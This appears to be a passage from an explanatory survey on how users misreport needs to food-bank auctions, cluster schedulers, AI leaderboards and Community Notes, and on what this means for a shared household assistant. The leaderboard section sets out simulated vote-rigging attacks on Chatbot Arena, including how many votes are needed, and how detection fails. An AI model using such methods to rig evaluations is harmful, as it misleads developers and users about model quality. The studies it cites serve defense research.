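The system also gave banks a reason to reveal food they didn't need. A bank can put its own surplus up for auction and keep the shares that the winner pays. Such sales added about 12 million pounds of food a year, which sold for 50% more than the average. An assistant could likewise offer people extra influence later for mentioning free time or spare equipment. That would discourage strategic silence, which audits rarely catch.

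### Protecting smaller food banks

Many directors feared that a market would favor large food banks, which have more staff to watch the auctions. Sealed bids prevented last-minute outbidding, and Feeding America posted all loads at least two hours before bidding closed. It also ran a three-month trial so that people could practice. The table shows how much food banks used four other safeguards, according to Prendergast's 2017 account.

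| Safeguard | Purpose | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-free credit | Lets smaller banks afford popular loads | 4% of winning bids in the first 18 months, about 11% from 2008 to 2011 |
| Joint bids | Let banks share a truckload | 1.2% to 2% of winning bids |
| Bidding by Feeding America's staff | Helps banks that find bidding difficult | Only while directors were on vacation |
| Appeals committee | Gives extra shares for needs that the poverty measure misses | Never |

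Prendergast found in 2022 that small food banks ended up with 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss in nutrition. This suggests that the market did not put them at a disadvantage.

The appeals committee is especially relevant to a person with unusual needs, such as Ana if she were ill. A food bank could ask it for a larger budget after, for example, a hurricane or a factory closure. No food bank ever applied, so the committee's record doesn't show whether a committee can tell real hardship from exaggeration.

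Prendergast gives two reasons why the currency worked. More than a million pounds of food arrived every day, so a bank that didn't find what it wanted could expect another chance soon. Food banks also stay in the system indefinitely, which makes saving worthwhile. Flatmates who share only a few important decisions a year, or who expect to move out soon, would have less use for tokens.

### Users who game the scheduler

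Companies often let many teams run programs on one cluster of computers. Software called a scheduler decides how much processor time and memory each user gets. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) developed a rule for dividing several resources at once. When they presented this work, they gave two examples of users gaming existing systems.

In the first case, a cloud provider set separate quotas for "map" steps, which process pieces of a dataset, and "reduce" steps, which combine the results. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran map steps in the slots meant for reduce steps.

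The second involved a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for instance 80% of the time. Users added useless loops to their programs to keep the processor occupied. This resembles Ben driving around the block to fake a need for the car, but it takes far less effort, so usage is weaker evidence of need here.

Both examples are anecdotes about unnamed companies. They show how users can game a system but include no figures on how many did.

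Users can also gain by exaggerating their needs if a scheduler is designed to keep as much of the cluster busy as possible. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and two users each need one processor and two gigabytes per task. Memory limits them to 50 tasks, which leaves half of the processors idle. If one user claims to need two processors per task, that user's tasks appear to use the whole cluster, so the scheduler favors them.

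Dominant resource fairness removes this advantage by comparing users by their largest share of any one resource. Whenever there is room, the next task goes to the user whose largest share is smallest. For example, a cluster might have 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory, with one user whose tasks each need one processor and 4 gigabytes, and another whose tasks each need three processors and 1 gigabyte. The first user gets three tasks and the second gets two, which gives each two thirds of the resource they use most. Claiming more per task makes a user's share grow faster, so the scheduler gives them fewer tasks. Running a busy loop also counts against the user, because the wasted processor time is part of their share.

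The guarantee assumes that the scheduler can divide resources into amounts of any size. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) shows that the guarantee can fail when tasks are indivisible. Suppose two users run the same kind of task and the cluster has room for four. If both are honest, each gets room for two. If one claims that each task needs three times as much as it does, that user gets a single allocation large enough for three tasks, and the other user gets room for one. Rounding small demands up would make the division more even, but users could no longer ask for small amounts.

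### Credits for lending spare capacity

A scheduler that treats people equally at each moment can still treat them unequally over time when their demand varies. Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), in *Karma*, examined usage records from Google and the database company Snowflake, and found that for 40% to 70% of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average.

In their example, three users share six units of computing over five periods. If the scheduler divides the units once, based on what users report at the start, one user gets 3 units of useful computing in total by being honest and 5 by exaggerating. Dividing the units again each period, based on current need, removes the reason to exaggerate. But one user then gets 10 units in total and another gets 5, although their average demand is the same.

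Karma keeps track of this with credits. Each user has an equal share of the cluster, and a fixed fraction of that share is guaranteed in every period. Everyone receives free credits for the rest. Users earn another credit for each guaranteed unit they don't need that someone else borrows, and they spend one credit for each unit they use beyond their guarantee. When there isn't enough for everyone, credits determine who has priority.

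Suppose Ana's team has a fair share of 10 units, of which 5 are guaranteed. It receives 5 free credits per period.

| Units used | Credits earned | Credits paid | Change in balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 5 | 11 | −6 |

If the team uses 4 units in one period and 16 in another, its credit balance ends up where it started, provided someone borrows the units it gave up. If it asks for 16 when it needs only 4, it wastes credits it could have used later.

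Vuppalapati and colleagues proved that no user can increase their total allocation by overstating demand in any period. Understating demand can help a user slightly, but only if they can predict everyone else's future demand. With $n$ users, a wrong prediction could reduce a user's total allocation by a factor proportional to $n$. The scheme has similar guarantees against colluding groups. These results assume that users want more computing for themselves and don't lie just to harm others.

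In tests on production workloads, Karma used as much of the available resources as a scheduler that reallocated them each period based only on users' current demands. Average performance was the same, but differences in performance between users fell by a factor of up to about 2.4. Karma was a working prototype, so the tests measured how well it shares resources but not how engineers would adapt to it over months of use. Some cloud companies already rent out virtual machines in a similar way, letting customers build up credits when they use little and spend them when they need more.

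Zahedi and Freeman (2026) show a limit of credits in *Credit Fairness*, which studies rules under which people who lend resources early have priority in getting them back later. They proved that a rule that treats everyone alike can combine this priority with either strategyproofness or full efficiency, but not both. The mechanism they propose is efficient, so it can't rule out all misreporting.

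A household assistant could keep a similar account of who gave up the car and who borrowed it. But computing units are interchangeable, whereas lending the car on a quiet Tuesday inconveniences Ana much less than lending it on the day of a job interview. If both earned her one credit, she would have a reason to offer the car only on quiet days. The assistant would need different prices in credits for different days, and bids could set them, as they do at Feeding America.

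### Lies that leave no record

An assistant in a group chat, a household or an office collects reports that are much harder to compare than bids or requests for memory. The tests by Yang and colleagues used simulated users, so they don't show how often real people would exaggerate to such an assistant, or whether its checks would stop them.

An assistant's logs would not settle this either. If Ana rates the heating 10 out of 10 and gets it, the log records the same request and decision whether or not she meant the rating. Operators mostly know about lies that failed or left an odd pattern, such as Overture's price cycles. Successful lies look like honest requests, so any count of detected lies likely understates the total.

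Such a count also depends on how thoroughly the operator checks. Suppose users make 1,000 requests and inflate 100 of them. If the assistant detects one inflated request in five, it records a rate of 2%. If better checks let it detect two in five, the recorded rate doubles to 4%, although users' behavior hasn't changed. A developer could easily mistake this increase for a rise in dishonesty, or take a low rate produced by weak checks as evidence that users are honest.

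Checking a random sample of requests would give a better estimate, because the sample would include requests that nobody had reason to suspect. Like audits, random checks would work better for factual claims than for ratings of how much something matters.

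## Deployed systems: coordinated votes on AI leaderboards and crowd-rated notes

Food banks and engineers mostly compete for themselves, but people who vote on public leaderboards of AI models or rate fact-checking notes on social media may gain more by acting together. A high rank can bring a developer customers and funding, and a political group may want to keep a correction off a popular post. Much of the data from both systems is public, so researchers can estimate how many coordinated votes would change a result.

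### How a leaderboard turns votes into ranks

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, shows a user two answers to the same question from two unnamed AI models. The user votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. The site gives the models the scores that best fit all the votes. As in reward models, the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between the two scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of the time.

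Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote on one pair can affect every model's rank. Suppose model A often beats model C. If C then wins more votes against model B, C's score rises and B's falls. A's wins over C now count for more, so A may overtake B without being in any of the new comparisons. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the Borda count, an older voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. Voters can exploit that rule by ranking a strong rival too low, and parties can do so by nominating extra candidates. The paper cites research documenting both tactics in elections in Kiribati.

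### How many votes it takes to change a rank

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated attacks on a copy of Chatbot Arena with 1.67 million past votes. They assumed that the attacker could recognize a chosen model's answers 95% of the time and voted only when that model seemed to be one of the two being compared.

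| Change in rank | Votes cast | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column is much larger because the chosen model appears in only about one comparison in 65.

An attacker who can also recognize the other models can raise a chosen model's rank by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated 20,000 votes by such an attacker, just over 1% of the votes already cast. The chosen model rose about 10 places, compared with 4 when the attacker used only comparisons that included it. It rose 5 or 6 places even when it never appeared. In a more realistic test with 25 models and imperfect recognition, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

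Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller public dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than 10. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. A gain of two or three places took less than 2% of all votes. On LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, that would be up to 100,000 votes.

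They also found that people can raise a model by up to 15 places while voting honestly, if they ask only questions that suit it. Similarly, Ana could ask the assistant to settle only questions on which she expects Ben to agree with her. Each of her reports would be true, but together they would make the two seem to agree more often than they do.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing very few votes can change which models lead on Chatbot Arena and on leaderboards for other tasks, such as search and web design. When scores are that close, chance can have the same effect as a small group of dishonest voters, so a surprising change in rank is not in itself a sign of manipulation.

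### Comparing voters with the crowd

Huang and colleagues tested whether a site could identify attackers by their voting patterns. Their test compares a person's votes with those expected from honest users and flags any pattern that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It can catch attackers who vote at random whenever their chosen model is absent. It fails if they follow the published ranking in those comparisons, because their votes then resemble those of honest users. The site could publish slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies the ranking also copies the errors. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the leaderboard less accurate.

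Min and colleagues found similar limits. When their simulated attacker mixed in some ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain in rank. They also tried discarding individual votes that contradicted past results. The strictest version reduced gains of 9 or 10 places to 6 or 7. But if one model beats another 75% of the time, a quarter of honest users prefer the weaker one, and this filter would discard all their votes.

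Most voters also have almost no voting history to examine. The 1.67 million votes came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. If the site tested every user with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag almost 4,800 honest people.

Operators rely heavily on making attacks expensive. When Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote, and detection of malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name, and it was adding logins and automated tests to check that voters are human. Together, logins and limits force an attacker to use many accounts. If each account can request at most 50 comparisons, an attack that needs 45,000 requires 900 accounts. Huang and colleagues estimated that without any defenses, the main expense would be about $440 for learning to recognize the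 models.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest two further changes. The site could group similar questions and give each group equal weight, so that asking many questions of one kind no longer helps. It could also give less weight to wins by low-ranked models. In their tests, this reduced the largest gain from adding copies of other models from 15 places to 8, although the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

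The researchers simulated all of these attacks and did not try to change a live ranking. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena stated that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard, though a successful attempt might leave no obvious trace. In a more public dispute about developers, Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that private testing before release and uneven sampling of models gave some companies an advantage. Fleisig and colleagues note that the extent of the problem is debated.

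### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain that a note needs support from people who usually disagree with one another. The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

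$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n .$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is how lenient the user is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a line that usually corresponds to political orientation. The algorithm fits these values to all the ratings, and X normally shows a note only if $i_n$ is above 0.40.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.17 and all raters are equally lenient, with $i_u = 0$. Ninety raters on one side, at $f_u = 0.5$, call a note helpful, and ten on the other side, at $f_u = -0.5$, call it unhelpful. Setting $f_n = 1$ explains the whole difference between the two sides and leaves $i_n = 0.33$. The note stays hidden although 90% of raters like it. If 80% of each side calls it helpful instead, $f_n$ is 0 and $i_n$ is 0.63, so the note appears. (The real algorithm also pulls all these values somewhat toward zero.)

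The algorithm uses people's past ratings to estimate their political position and leniency, and to decide whether to count their ratings. According to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), the system includes only people who have rated at least ten notes, and it recalculates the scores after removing unreliable raters. To remain, a rater must match the system's own verdicts in at least two thirds of their ratings. After adjusting for leniency and political position, the algorithm gives the remaining raters equal influence over a note's score.

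### What coordinated raters could do

A group can try to fake broad agreement by building up records that make its members look like opponents and then supporting the same note. Selvam and colleagues tested this on a copy of X's data with 127 million ratings. Up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-median scores could pass the threshold with fewer than ten additional ratings. The figure was 7.0% when the added ratings were limited to the range of political positions that the simulated accounts had managed to reach. No note that the system had scored as clearly unhelpful could pass with fewer than ten.

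X requires each contributor to verify a phone number, which Selvam and colleagues estimate costs about $3 a month, so ten accounts would cost about $30 a month. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and the study led X to add a defense. X now recalculates a note's score using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and doesn't show the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them about, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts.

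X has other safeguards that the 10.7% figure doesn't account for. It looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating histories, much as Jackson and Sonnenschein's joint test checks combinations of reports. X's check works better the more often a group reuses its accounts. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but accounts that already pose as opponents can easily meet that requirement. A bad note that becomes visible also attracts more raters, who may vote it down again.

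Coordinated raters might also try to hide good notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters worked together against helpful notes from one political side, the system published none of the notes it should have published from that side, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, a coordinated group of as few as 5% of raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes. In X's data from June 2025, 5% of the 1.15 million raters would be about 58,000 people, though a smaller group might be enough on a topic that few people rate.

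The filter for unreliable raters judges people by verdicts they help produce, so it doesn't solve this problem. In another simulation, the bad raters opposed all helpful notes without coordinating. The filter removed most of them while they were rare, but once they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the verdicts enough to look reliable.

### Giving reliable raters more influence

A system can adjust each rater's influence by degrees instead of either keeping or removing the rater. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) replaces $i_n$ in the formula with $\rho_u i_n$, where $\rho_u$ measures how closely a rater's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after allowing for politics. Raters with a higher $\rho_u$ have more influence.

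Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They replaced the ratings of some active users with purely partisan, random or always-positive ones. In about 96% of comparisons between an honest rater and a corrupted one, the honest rater had the higher $\rho_u$. When 1,000 raters were corrupted, their average $\rho_u$ was 0.48, compared with 1.00 for honest raters, so they kept about half of their influence. In separate tests, coordinated attacks on particular notes shifted the notes' scores substantially less under the new method than under the existing one.

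Measuring a person's reliability accurately takes many ratings. Goyal and colleagues split each person's ratings randomly in half and estimated reliability from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. The average $\rho_u$ was nearly the same on both political sides, so the method doesn't seem to penalize either one. But it does not guarantee that honesty is everyone's best strategy, since people could still build credibility with honest ratings and then misreport on the few notes that matter to them.

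The new method also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to come equally close to its own later estimates. This shows how quickly its scores settle, but not whether they are right.

### Useful notes that nobody sees

Requiring broad agreement keeps many notes hidden. Of the 437,396 notes in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), X displayed 10.0% at some point, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. Many hidden notes may deserve to stay hidden, but Truong and colleagues cite a study that found users were never shown an accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts that had one. They also cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it.

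Smaller language communities rate a smaller share of notes helpful. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, reports an average of 10.9% in languages with more than 1,000 notes and 7.34% in languages with 100 to 999. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none that reached "helpful" status. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share of helpful notes has generally declined since May 2024 and suggests that writers may leave if nobody sees their work.

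It is hard to tell how much of this loss of helpful notes comes from deliberate manipulation. Truong and colleagues cite reports of people giving notes low ratings for political reasons, but their figures on coordinated attacks come from simulations. Even with only honest raters, their simulated system left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished under fairly favorable conditions, and over 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. When every rater rated every note and nobody was strongly partisan, it left only 1.3% unpublished. So too few ratings per note may explain much of the loss.

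### Identity, records and evidence

The two systems differ in how much they know about the people who vote.

| | Chatbot Arena | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anonymous at first, with logins added later | Verified phone number |
| Use of past behavior | Can flag suspicious voters, but accepted votes count equally | Estimates each rater's position and removes unreliable raters |
| What it can check a vote against | Other people's votes | Other people's ratings |

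Neither AI leaderboards nor Community Notes checks what users submit against independent evidence, as Hao and Duan's navigation company does when it checks drivers' reports against road sensors. A leaderboard vote expresses a preference, so a sincere vote can't be wrong. Community Notes could in principle check the factual claims in a note, but it doesn't verify them itself, and Goyal and colleagues point out that any official verdict on political notes would draw criticism from one side or both.

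### From a million raters to three flatmates

An assistant for Ana, Ben and Carla has three known users, so Ben can't create a hundred accounts. But with one ally he would control two thirds of the votes, far more than the 5% to 20% that was enough in the simulations by Truong and colleagues.

In such a small group, a filter based on agreement can remove the wrong person. Suppose the flatmates answer yes-or-no questions, the majority decides, and the assistant ignores anyone who agrees with the majority less than two thirds of the time. If all three answer honestly and independently, and each is equally likely to say yes or no, each agrees with the majority 75% of the time. If Ben and Carla always give the same answer, they always agree with the majority, while Ana agrees with it only half the time. The assistant would then ignore Ana, even though she is the only one certain to be reporting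 her own view.

Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree would protect her better, because Ben and Carla could not outvote her. But it would also let her block anything they both want. Ben and Carla could respond by staging arguments about the sofa, so that when they later agree about who gets the small bedroom, they look like people who usually disagree. A household also has no neutral outcome comparable to leaving a post on X without a note. If the flatmates can't agree about the heating, it stays off, which is what Ben wanted.

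X's new defense also loses most of its value among three flatmates. Asking a random 1% of a large population makes it hard to get enough allies into the sample, but if the assistant asks one flatmate at random, it picks Ben or Carla two thirds of the time. The assistant can still choose the questions itself, as X does. If it regularly asks all three about the same decisions, nobody can influence what it learns by raising only the topics that suit them.

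In a group of three, everyone can answer every question, so the assistant avoids the shortage of ratings that keeps many notes hidden. It may also have evidence that neither platform has, such as whether Ben drove the car that he and Carla both said he needed.
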